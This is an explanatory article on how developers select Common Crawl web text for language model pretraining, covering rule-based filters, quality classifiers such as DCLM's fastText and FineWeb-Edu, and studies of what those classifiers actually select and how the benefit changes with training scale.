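# Selecting Common Crawl text by quality for language model pretraining, and how the benefit changes with scale

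## What is Common Crawl, and why select from it?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, an algorithm adjusts the model until it predicts a very large body of text well. Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Web crawls supplied 60% of the training tokens of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 84% of those of the Falcon models, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023). Developers usually discard most of the archive because much of it makes poor training material. They choose what to keep using methods that range from simple rules about punctuation to small models that score every page.

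The Common Crawl Foundation runs the archive and adds to it in rounds, or snapshots. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports over 250 billion pages since 2007, in 97 snapshots by February 2024. Between September 2025 and August 2026, the monthly crawls that Common Crawl announced each held 1.97 to 2.61 billion pages. The August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages, or 360 TiB of uncompressed content (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Only 0.7 billion of its addresses were new to the archive, so successive snapshots overlap a good deal.

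Common Crawl was not designed with language models in mind. Its crawler decides what to fetch mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few link steps separate a site from the rest of the web. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, found almost no correlation between how thoroughly the crawler covers a site and how many of its pages a strict quality filter would keep.

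### What the raw text looks like

Common Crawl distributes each page both as raw HTML, in WARC files, and as extracted plain text, in WET files. The plain text is much smaller and easier to use, but Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, found it full of navigation menus and advertisements. They extracted the text again from the HTML with a tool that tries to isolate the main content.

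The method used to extract text from web pages affects how well the trained model performs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on text from three extraction methods, filtered by the same rules. On a benchmark average where 0 means random guessing and 100 a perfect score, the WET text that Common Crawl provides led to a score of 20.7, compared with 24.1 for resiliparse and 24.5 for trafilatura, two extraction tools. Resiliparse ran eight times faster than trafilatura, so Li and colleagues used it to build DCLM-Pool, a corpus of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens that covers all of Common Crawl before 2023. Many later studies choose their text from this pool.

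Even good extraction leaves a lot of useless text. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, judged that most of Common Crawl's extracted text was gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates rather than natural language. Other pages are lists of keywords generated by programs to attract search engines. In *CCNet* (2019), an early pipeline for cleaning the archive, paragraphs that recur across pages made up 70% of a snapshot's text, many of them cookie warnings, menus and contact details. The archive is also mostly English, at nearly 60% of documents according to the Falcon report, which ranks Mandarin Chinese only sixth.

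### Tokens, loss and compute

Researchers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Common Crawl part of Soldaini and colleagues' corpus has 1,928 billion words and 2,479 billion tokens, or about 1.3 tokens per word. An epoch is one full pass of training over a dataset, so training for 10 billion tokens on a dataset of 2 billion tokens takes five epochs. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Small research models have a few hundred million, and the largest models have a trillion or more.

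Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual next token, averaged over the tokens of a text. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives 0. A model that guesses evenly among about 50,000 tokens, a common vocabulary size, has a loss of about 10.8. Validation loss is the loss on text held out from training. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) reached a best loss of 3.37 with a small sample of unfiltered web text. That is a perplexity of about 29, meaning that on average the model was as unsure as if it had to choose evenly among 29 tokens.

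Training compute is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. The usual estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens, because each parameter needs about two operations per token for the prediction and four more for the correction. Training a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens therefore takes about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

### The usual pipeline

After extraction, most pipelines filter by language, apply a set of rules, remove duplicates and finally score what remains for quality.

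For the language step, a small classifier predicts the language of each page from short sequences of letters. Developers set different thresholds. Soldaini and colleagues kept any page with an English score of at least 0.5, which removed 61.7% of their data by size. Raffel and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.99.

The rules come next. Two sets have been especially influential, and both are simple enough to state in full. Raffel and colleagues wrote the first for C4, a dataset of about 750 GB that they built from the April 2019 crawl:

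- Keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
- Drop pages with fewer than five sentences.
- Drop pages that contain any word from a published list of obscene terms.
- Drop lines that contain the word "Javascript", since many pages carry a warning to switch it on.
- Drop pages with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum".
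- Drop pages with a curly bracket, which is common in code and rare in prose.
- Where the same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the dataset, keep one copy.

DeepMind wrote the second set for its Gopher model and published it in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. It may have at most one hash sign and at most one ellipsis for every ten words. No more than 90% of its lines may start with a bullet point, and no more than 30% may end in an ellipsis. At least 80% of its words must contain a letter. It must also include at least two of eight common English words, or stop words: *the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have* and *with*. This last test removes pages that pass as English but contain no English sentences.

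A further group of Gopher rules removes repetitive pages. They count lines, paragraphs and n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and reject a page that exceeds any one of these limits:

| Measurement within one page | Limit |
|---|---|
| Duplicate lines, as a share of all lines | 30% |
| Duplicate paragraphs, as a share of all paragraphs | 30% |
| Characters inside duplicate lines | 20% |
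| Characters inside duplicate paragraphs | 20% |
| Characters inside the most frequent 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram | 20%, 18%, 16% |
| Characters inside all duplicate 5-grams, 6-grams and so on up to 10-grams | 15%, 14%, 13%, 12%, 11%, 10% |

A page of 1,000 characters that repeats "cheap flights" 21 times fails because that one 2-gram makes up a quarter of its characters. DeepMind reasoned that heavy repetition usually goes with uninformative content, and that language models already tend to fall into loops when they write. To test the pipeline, DeepMind trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5 GB of text from each stage. The quality rules sharply lowered the loss on all three test sets, and deduplication lowered it further. But 5 GB is only a little over a billion tokens, so the test covers very short training runs.

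Individual rules differ greatly in how much text they remove. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) tested the C4 rules one at a time. The rule about final punctuation gave the biggest single gain on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, but it removed around 30% of all tokens. The curly-bracket rule removed 2.8%, and the rules on "lorem ipsum", Javascript and cookie policies removed less than 0.5% each. Together, all the rules except the punctuation rule removed about 7% and did better than the punctuation rule alone, so the FineWeb team left out the punctuation rule. Soldaini and colleagues, however, found that the Gopher rules plus the punctuation rule worked best in their tests with a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

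Rules of this kind are still in use. The *FLUX* pipeline (2026) applies the Gopher thresholds unchanged. *FineWeb2* (2025) makes a new stop-word list for each language but still requires two stop words per page. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses counts of curly brackets and repeated 10-grams alongside scores from a learned classifier.

Deduplication then removes exact and near copies of text that appears on many pages, using a technique called MinHash to find the near copies with little compute. The last step is a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document. Early on, the Gopher and RefinedWeb teams both avoided this step because a classifier trained on a chosen set of "good" documents may remove certain dialects and writing styles unnoticed.

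### How much text survives

To build RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues first blocked 4.6 million domains, mostly adult or fraudulent sites. After they extracted the text and kept only English, 48% of the original documents remained. The Gopher rules and a filter for stray lines such as "3 likes" reduced this to 23%. After deduplication, nearly 90% of the archive was gone, but five trillion tokens remained.

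They then trained models on the text from three of these stages and averaged their accuracy over six benchmark tasks. A model of 1 billion parameters scored 52.7% on the text before the rules, 54.3% after the rules and 56.2% after deduplication. A model of 3 billion parameters, which also trained on about twice as many tokens, scored 57.4%, 58.2% and 59.8%. The rules added 1.6 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger. The Falcon report estimates the noise in these scores at about 0.7 points, so the difference between the two gains may well be chance. On OSCAR-22.01, another dataset made from Common Crawl, the rules lowered the smaller model's score by 0.4 points.

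Mohri and colleagues measured the retention rate, the share of tokens a filter keeps, on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool. The first three rows of the table show filters applied separately to the whole sample. The RefinedWeb row shows the full set of rules before deduplication. DCLM-Baseline, the dataset Li and colleagues selected from the pool, adds deduplication and a quality classifier.

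| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Gopher repetition rules | 45.3% |
| Stop words | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb (all rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (all rules, deduplication, classifier) | 2.1% |

The filters overlap. A page in Russian fails both the English test and the stop-word test. If the first three filters removed pages independently, only about 6% of the text would pass all three, but 13% passes the complete set of RefinedWeb rules, which includes them. The English figure is far below the share of English documents in the Falcon report, probably in part because the tokenizer splits other languages into more tokens.

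The 2.1% figure is slightly high. The published DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. A small sample contains fewer duplicates than the whole archive, which likely explains the gap.

### Why the size of the training run matters

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this pattern. A basic form, for D training tokens and N parameters, is

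loss = A·D^(−α) + B·N^(−β) + E

The first term is the error from limited data, and the second is the error from limited model size. E is the error that remains however large the data and the model become, since no text is entirely predictable. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α, β and E from many training runs. If α were 0.3, for example, each doubling of the data would shrink the first term by about 19%.

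Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D floating-point operations, so under a fixed compute budget a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest at the compute-optimal split, where α·A·D^(−α) equals β·B·N^(−β) and 1% more data would help as much as 1% more parameters. In its 2022 Chinchilla work, DeepMind put this split at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, should train on 3.5 trillion tokens. If that ratio stays constant, a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text.

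Developers now go far beyond that ratio. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, and Mohri and colleagues use DeepSeek V4's 600 tokens per parameter as their guide to current practice. The extra tokens make training less efficient, but they let a smaller model reach the same performance, and a smaller model costs less to run.

The formula has no term for quality. Better text changes the constants, which lowers the loss for the same number of tokens. The formula also assumes every token is new, but a strict filter leaves fewer new tokens to train on.

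For a small run this limit hardly matters. A model of 6.9 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter needs 138 billion tokens, less than a tenth of a percent of DCLM-Pool. Nearly all of the pool will go unused regardless, so it makes sense to take the best part. A model of a trillion parameters at the same ratio needs 20 trillion tokens, more than five times what DCLM-Baseline holds. At 600 tokens per parameter it would need 600 trillion, more than the entire pool. Newer crawls add to the supply, but not on that scale. A developer who runs out of selected text has to repeat it, loosen the filter or stop filtering. Studies from 2025 and 2026 partly disagree on which of these works best and how large a run must be before the answer changes.

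## How do classifiers score web pages for quality?

Most developers build a quality classifier, the last step of the usual pipeline, in the same way. They collect examples of text they consider good, along with ordinary crawl pages, and train a fast model to tell the two apart. They then run the model over every page in the pool and keep the highest-scoring share. The designs differ mainly in the source of the good examples and the size of the model.

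### The GPT-3 filter

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used this method early on in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. Their positive examples came from Wikipedia, books found on the web, and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points. Their negative examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl.

The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts. A hash function assigns each word to one of a fixed number of slots, so a page becomes a list of counts, one per slot. The regression multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the good examples score high and the crawl pages score low.

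Brown and colleagues did not cut at a fixed score. They kept a page if

np.random.pareto(α) > 1 − score

with α = 9. The left side is a random number from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. NumPy's function draws from a version of the Pareto distribution that starts at 0, where the chance of exceeding a value x is (1 + x)^(−α). Putting 1 − score in place of x gives the chance of keeping a page:

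P(keep) = (2 − score)^(−α)

| Score | Chance of keeping the page (α = 9) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.75 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The version of the Pareto distribution matters because the textbook one starts at 1, so every draw from it would exceed 1 − score and the filter would keep nearly everything.

The random draw lets through a few pages that look nothing like the good examples. This partly addresses the concern that later led the Gopher and RefinedWeb teams to avoid classifiers. Brown and colleagues chose α to match the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to WebText, and report that the filter lowered the loss on a range of text unlike the training data. Filtering and deduplication together cut 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB, or about 400 billion tokens. GPT-3 trained on less than half of that, so at this scale a strict filter did not require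 repeating any data.

### DCLM-Baseline: fastText on words and word pairs

Li and colleagues followed the same plan for DCLM-Baseline with different examples and a different model, fastText. This is an open-source text classifier that runs on ordinary processors. It scores a page in four steps:

1. It splits the page into words. In Li and colleagues' version it also lists every pair of neighbouring words, or bigram.
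2. It looks up a vector for each word and each pair. A vector is a list of numbers, often 100, that training has set.
3. It averages all these vectors into one.
4. It multiplies the average by a set of weights for each label, "good" and "ordinary", and converts the two results into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "good" is the score.

There are too many possible word pairs to store a vector for each, so *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), which introduced fastText, hashes the pairs into 10 million slots. Pairs that land in the same slot share a vector.

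With only two labels, each word or pair contributes one fixed number, positive if it is typical of the good examples and negative if it is typical of ordinary pages. If m is the mean of these contributions, the page's score is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). For example, if the contributions are +2, +1, −4 and −3, the mean is −1 and the score is 0.27. Word order counts only within pairs, so shuffling a page's sentences would barely change its score.

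Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 400,000 documents, half of them good examples. They took 100,000 of the good examples from OpenHermes-2.5, a public collection of instructions paired with answers. The other 100,000 came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each Reddit example joins a question to its top-scoring answer, which needed a score of at least 5 in a thread with at least three comments.

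The contrast set was a random sample of pages that had already passed the RefinedWeb rules, so the classifier had to learn more than how to spot obvious junk. Li and colleagues extracted these pages with trafilatura, which removes more menus and notices than resiliparse. They suspected that a classifier would otherwise rely on the menus and notices instead of the main text.

They then scored the pool and kept the top 10% of documents. According to *FLUX*, which reuses the classifier, the original cutoff is a score of about 0.018, so a page can pass even if the classifier gives it less than a 2% chance of belonging with the good examples. Nearly all scores are close to zero because very few web pages look like answers to instructions. This does no harm, because the filter only needs the scores to rank pages correctly.

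To choose this set-up, Li and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models for 138 billion tokens on the text selected by several versions of it. The table gives the benchmark average they used to compare extraction methods, along with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing yields 25%. OpenWebText2 is an open imitation of WebText.

| Good examples | Share of documents kept | Benchmark average | MMLU |
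|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The fourth row approximates the examples chosen for GPT-3, and it scores 3.5 points below the instruction data. Adding word pairs to single words raised the score by only 1.0 point, and single words alone did slightly better on a wider set of 53 tasks. Li and colleagues could not repeat enough runs to measure random variation in the scores, so differences of about a point are uncertain. The MMLU scores are all close to chance, so they are not very informative at this size.

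### FineWeb-Edu: copying a large model's ratings

Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, trained its classifier on ratings instead of a ready-made set of good documents. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes how the team had a large language model rate ordinary web pages and then trained a small model to reproduce its ratings, a method known as distillation.

The team drew 460,000 random pages from one snapshot and gave them to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a rating of educational value from 0 to 5, built up one point at a time:

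- 1 point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements.
- 2 points for material that bears on education but is superficial or badly organised.
- 3 points for a coherent page that would suit a school and explains key concepts, much as a textbook's introduction does.
- 4 points for something close to a textbook chapter or a full tutorial, pitched no higher than grade school.
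- 5 points for outstanding teaching material with detailed reasoning and nothing irrelevant.

The large model wrote a short justification before each total score. The team tried several scoring formats, and adding up points worked best. The team limited the prompt to school level so that the model would not favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

Rating all of FineWeb this way would have taken as much compute as training a 70-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, running a model of that size over FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens takes 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The 460,000 rated pages, at an average of 1,200 tokens each, hold only about one in 27,000 of those tokens.

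The small model has two parts. The first, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, is an existing model with about 110 million parameters that turns a page into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar pages get similar embeddings. The second part is a linear regression, which predicts the rating as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. The team trained the regression on 410,000 of the rated pages and left the embedding model unchanged.

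The team rounded each prediction to a whole number and kept pages with 3 or more. On the 50,000 rated pages it had held back, the classifier's choices had an F1 score of 82% against the large model's ratings. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted pages that the large model rated 3 or more, with recall, the share of pages rated 3 or more by the large model that the classifier accepted. If precision and recall are about equal, the large model rated nearly one in five of the accepted pages below 3.

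The team also tried other thresholds, training a model of 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens for each. A threshold of 3 gave the best average score, balancing gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning against results on tests such as HellaSwag.

The result, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. In a longer test with 350 billion training tokens, a 1.71-billion-parameter model scored 37% on MMLU when trained on FineWeb-Edu and 33% when trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57% with FineWeb-Edu and 46% with FineWeb.

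### Nemotron-CC: several classifiers and five tiers

The classifiers behind DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu mostly accept different pages. For Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* dataset, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran both on one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier accepted, both accepted 10.1%, only the DCLM classifier accepted 54.4%, and only the FineWeb-Edu classifier accepted 35.4%. A developer who uses just one of them therefore discards millions of pages that the other would keep.

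Su and colleagues therefore combined three classifiers. One is the DCLM fastText model. The other two follow the FineWeb-Edu design and use the same 460,000 pages, but one learned from ratings by Mixtral 8x22B and the other from ratings by Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Su and colleagues left out the original FineWeb-Edu classifier for licensing reasons, since it learned from Llama 3's ratings.

The three classifiers produce scores on different scales, so Su and colleagues sorted the documents by each classifier's score and split them into 20 buckets of about 5% each, numbered from 0 (lowest) to 19 (highest). A document's final score is the highest of its three bucket numbers. A page in buckets 6, 9 and 19 gets 19, so a high score from any one classifier is enough to give a page a high final score.

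This rule makes the top bucket larger. The bucket would hold 5% of documents if the three classifiers always agreed, and 14.3% (1 − 0.95³) if their scores were independent. It holds 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that the classifiers' top choices overlap little, although shares of tokens and documents are not quite the same measure.

A high bucket number does not guarantee that a page is useful for training, so Su and colleagues tested each bucket. They took a model of 8 billion parameters that was 70% of the way through its training and continued with 50 billion more tokens. In each test, 34% of the text came from the bucket in question and 66% from the usual mix. They averaged the results over nine tasks and grouped the 20 buckets into five quality tiers:

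| Quality tier | Buckets | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 | 20.4% |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 | 9.2% |

The tiers let a developer decide how much of each to use instead of discarding everything below a single cutoff. Su and colleagues found that hand-written rules and a perplexity filter removed 18% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as high quality, so they applied these filters only to lower-quality text. In a test with 8-billion-parameter models, this raised MMLU from 54.1% to 57.5% compared with filtering everything. The average on the other tasks barely changed, from 60.9 to 60.6.

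To compare the classifiers directly, Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 1 trillion tokens on the pages that each one rated as high quality:

| Classifier | Share of tokens rated high quality | MMLU | Average of nine other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| DCLM (fastText) | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| Mixtral ratings | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Nemotron-4 340B ratings | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 |
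| Three combined | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 |

The combination scores only slightly higher on the tests, and the difference may be due to chance. Its main benefit is that it finds more than twice as much text as the DCLM classifier with no loss in results.

The FLUX pipeline uses the same idea with two fastText models and keeps a page if either score passes its threshold. One is the DCLM classifier, and the other identifies pages that resemble benchmark questions. From one 2025 snapshot, FLUX kept 50 billion tokens, while the DCLM pipeline kept 40 billion. Part of the difference comes from FLUX's less strict filtering rules earlier in the pipeline.

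### What it costs to score a page

Scoring models differ greatly in how much arithmetic they do per page. The estimates below are for a page of 1,200 tokens, the average in DCLM-Pool. The first two rows assume two operations per parameter per token. For fastText, the estimate assumes the page has about 920 words and as many word pairs, each with a vector of 100 numbers to add up.

| Scoring model | Operations per page |
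|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | about 170 trillion |
| Embedding model with 110 million parameters | about 260 billion |
| fastText | about 200,000 |

In practice the gap in time is smaller. FLUX reports that classifying 100 billion tokens took 30 minutes with a single fastText model and 1,290 minutes with a 110-million-parameter model of the BERT type, a common design for text classifiers. That is about 0.02 milliseconds per page against 0.9, a ratio of 43. FastText probably spends most of its time reading text and fetching vectors from memory, while larger models usually run on GPUs, which do arithmetic very quickly. FineWeb-Edu's 6,000 GPU hours come to about 1.7 milliseconds per page, so the two reports roughly agree on how long a small neural classifier takes per page.

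The extra compute that larger classifiers need seems to bring little benefit. In Su and colleagues' comparison, text selected by the fastText model led to a higher score on MMLU than text selected by FineWeb-Edu's larger classifier, but a lower average on the other nine tests. The lower average is entirely due to one test of social reasoning, where fastText's selection scored 33.9 and FineWeb-Edu's scored 45.8. On the remaining eight tests, fastText's selection averaged 61.5 and FineWeb-Edu's averaged 60.6. Li and colleagues also asked a 7-billion-parameter model whether each page was suitable for pretraining. The results were worse than with fastText, and the method needed too much compute to use at scale.

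A weak classifier can still work as a filter, probably because it only has to decide whether each page falls above or below a quality cutoff. Most of its mistakes are likely to be near the cutoff, where the pages are of similar quality, so swapping one for another changes little.

The labels are also only a stand-in for how much a page improves the model that trains on it, so a classifier that copies them more exactly does not necessarily choose better text. Li and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. Changing the good examples moved the benchmark average by 3.5 to 6.3 points, while giving the classifier word pairs moved it by 1.0.

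A faster classifier also lets a developer choose from more text. If a developer needs 100 billion tokens and has time to score 250 billion with the slower model, they must keep 40% of the text they score. In the same time, fastText could score about 10.8 trillion tokens, and the developer could keep less than 1%. Even a rougher ranking may find better pages in a pool 43 times larger. This advantage disappears once a training run needs most of the available text, because the developer must then score all of it and keep most of it.

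### Languages with few good examples

These three datasets are all in English, where good examples are easy to find. Many other languages have too few to train a classifier. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one classifier could work for many languages.

Their classifier uses embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on more than 100 languages that gives similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings in any language. A small neural network scores each embedding. For good examples, they pooled up to 100,000 documents per language, mostly exam questions, chat conversations and text related to Wikipedia. For contrast, they used random pages from FineWeb2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb.

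They filtered FineWeb2 in four languages and trained a model of 1 billion parameters for 103 billion tokens on each result. The filters kept 10% of the text in French, Spanish and Chinese and 56% in Arabic, which has less text to choose from. The table shows average accuracy on each language's benchmarks:

| Filter | French | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 36.4% | 40.2% | not reported |
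| Classifier for that language only | 40.9% | 37.5% | 41.9% | 37.1% |
| One classifier for all languages | 40.6% | 38.6% | 42.4% | 37.6% |

Retraining the classifier with a different random sample shifted the final accuracy by 0.8 points in French and 0.3 in Arabic, so most of the differences between the shared and dedicated classifiers are too small to interpret. Both did better than no filter in all three languages for which Turki and colleagues report that comparison. A shared classifier that roughly matches a dedicated one is good enough for a language with few examples of its own.

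Turki and colleagues report a 1.2-point gain in French for a shared classifier that keeps 15% of the text over a French one that keeps 10%. When both kept 10%, the shared classifier was slightly behind, so some or all of the gain may come from keeping more text.

They also replaced the random pages used as contrast examples with pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentile, which tend to be fluent but uninformative. With these harder examples, the French classifier's result rose from 40.9% to 41.7%, about as much as using a different random sample can change it.

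In another test they trained a classifier only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to filter French. It ranked French pages much as the French classifier did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. The resulting model scored 41.5%. A classifier trained on other Romance languages but not French had a correlation of only 0.71. Turki and colleagues suggest that it had learned grammatical patterns that do not carry over to French, but its good examples also differed from the Nordic classifier's, which may explain the gap. They could not tell whether the Nordic classifier had learned a general sign of good writing or only formatting that its examples share across languages, such as the layout of Wikipedia pages and chat transcripts.

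## What do quality classifiers actually select?

*The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) reports results from Apple that do not fit the usual explanation for why quality classifiers work. In that explanation, the classifiers find web pages similar to the good examples, and developers train on those pages because good text is scarce. The researchers presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

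### Better test scores, worse predictions

Nait Saada and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. An existing model turned each page into an embedding of 384 numbers, and a logistic regression learned to tell the embeddings of good examples from those of ordinary pages. They repeated this with five sets of good examples:

- OpenOrca, 3 million texts written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4
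- KnowledgePile, 1 million scientific papers and blog posts
- OpenWebMath, 6.3 million mathematical web pages
- the mixture of OpenHermes-2.5 and Reddit answers behind DCLM-Baseline
- ARC-Easy, about 2,250 questions from the easier part of ARC

For each set, they kept different shares of the highest-scoring pages and trained 350-million-parameter models on 8 billion tokens, without repeating any text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter, except with OpenWebMath, where the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because the selected pages were too specialised.

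If a stricter filter selects pages more like the good examples, models trained on those pages should have lower loss on the good examples. Loss kept falling as the filter became stricter only when the good examples were ARC-Easy. With the other sets, it fell at first and then rose, so the selected pages were becoming less like the good examples even as test scores went up. Models trained with the strictest filters based on OpenOrca and KnowledgePile had higher loss on those sets than a model trained on unfiltered text.

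### The filter also sorts the good examples

The reason lies in what the score measures. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of good examples and pool pages, gives a page x the score

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_pool(x))

where p_good(x) is how common such a page is among the good examples and p_pool(x) is how common it is in the pool. Suppose that biographies make up 20% of the good examples and 10% of the pool, while worked proofs make up 5% of the good examples and 0.1% of the pool. Biographies score 0.67 and proofs score 0.98. A strict filter keeps the proofs and may drop every biography, although biographies are four times as common among the good examples. A page gets a high score partly for being unlike the rest of the web.

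Nait Saada and colleagues sorted the documents in KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by classifier score, then measured each model's loss on each group. As the filter tightened, loss on the highest-scoring group fell steadily and loss on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply. Average loss across the groups fell and then rose. In effect, the filter had discarded the part of KnowledgePile that looks most like ordinary web text.

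Removing that part did not lower test scores. The high-scoring groups are closer to ARC-Easy in embedding space. Further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile also improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy accuracy, while the same amount of training on the whole set did not.

Unlike the classifier, importance sampling imitates the good examples. It groups the pool into clusters of similar pages and draws from each cluster so that the result matches the mix of good examples. With OpenOrca as the good examples, it gave low loss on OpenOrca but worse test results than the classifier. Low loss on the good examples came with better test results only when those examples were the test itself.

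Nait Saada and colleagues also report that training on selected text can beat training on the high-quality set, even when that set is large enough to use without repetition. OpenOrca is too small for this comparison, so they built a larger stand-in. They ranked the pool using a classifier with OpenOrca as the good examples, and treated the top 20% as a new high-quality set. They used this set as the good examples for a second classifier and kept the top 1%. The model trained on the 1% selection reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for the model trained on the new high-quality set. But the stand-in is filtered web text, so the experiment mainly compares a strict filter with a loose one. It remains untested whether filtered web pages can beat a large body of textbooks or other curated writing.

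Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering is valuable mainly because it removes bad text at scale, and that a tiny "golden" subset is a poor goal. Removing noise is probably only part of the explanation. If it were the whole explanation, any sensible set of good examples would lead to the same text being removed, and the choice of set would hardly matter. The choice mattered a great deal in Li and colleagues' tests, and Nait Saada and colleagues found no set that was best on every benchmark.

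### A definition of quality based on training

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a definition of quality that does not depend on benchmarks, which they call data-conditioning. Take a clean dataset and a dirty one, and train a model on each for the same number of tokens. The clean dataset is better conditioned if its model predicts the *dirty* text at least as well as the model that trained on the dirty text:

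loss of the clean-trained model on dirty text ≤ loss of the dirty-trained model on dirty text

If training were perfect, a model trained on clean text could at best tie with a model trained on dirty text when both are tested on dirty text, because nothing would prepare a model for a kind of text better than that text. Real training stops early and finds imperfect solutions, so a model can learn faster from clean text and do better even on dirty text. A developer with enough clean text would then have no reason to train on the dirty text.

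They first tested the definition on text they had deliberately damaged by shuffling the tokens within a chosen share of documents. They trained models at each level of damage and tested every model on every level. Training on less damaged text mostly improved predictions on more damaged text, as the definition requires. The main exception was training on completely undamaged text. They repeated the test with models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and fitted scaling laws to the losses. The pattern mostly held as models grew but became narrower with more training tokens.

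Groups of pages sorted by classifier score showed no such order. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5%, possibly because the middling pages are more varied. A higher classifier score therefore does not mean cleaner text in the way that less shuffling does. The filter can still be useful, because developers use it to raise test scores and this definition of cleanness concerns only the prediction of text. Shuffling tokens is also a much cruder change than any difference between two fluent pages.

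### Style, length and topic

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much presentation affects the score. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information in each page. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two similar classifiers that Nvidia trained for Nemotron-CC. The last column gives the share of pages originally scoring 2 or less that reached the usual threshold of 3 after rewriting.

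| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-4 340B ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

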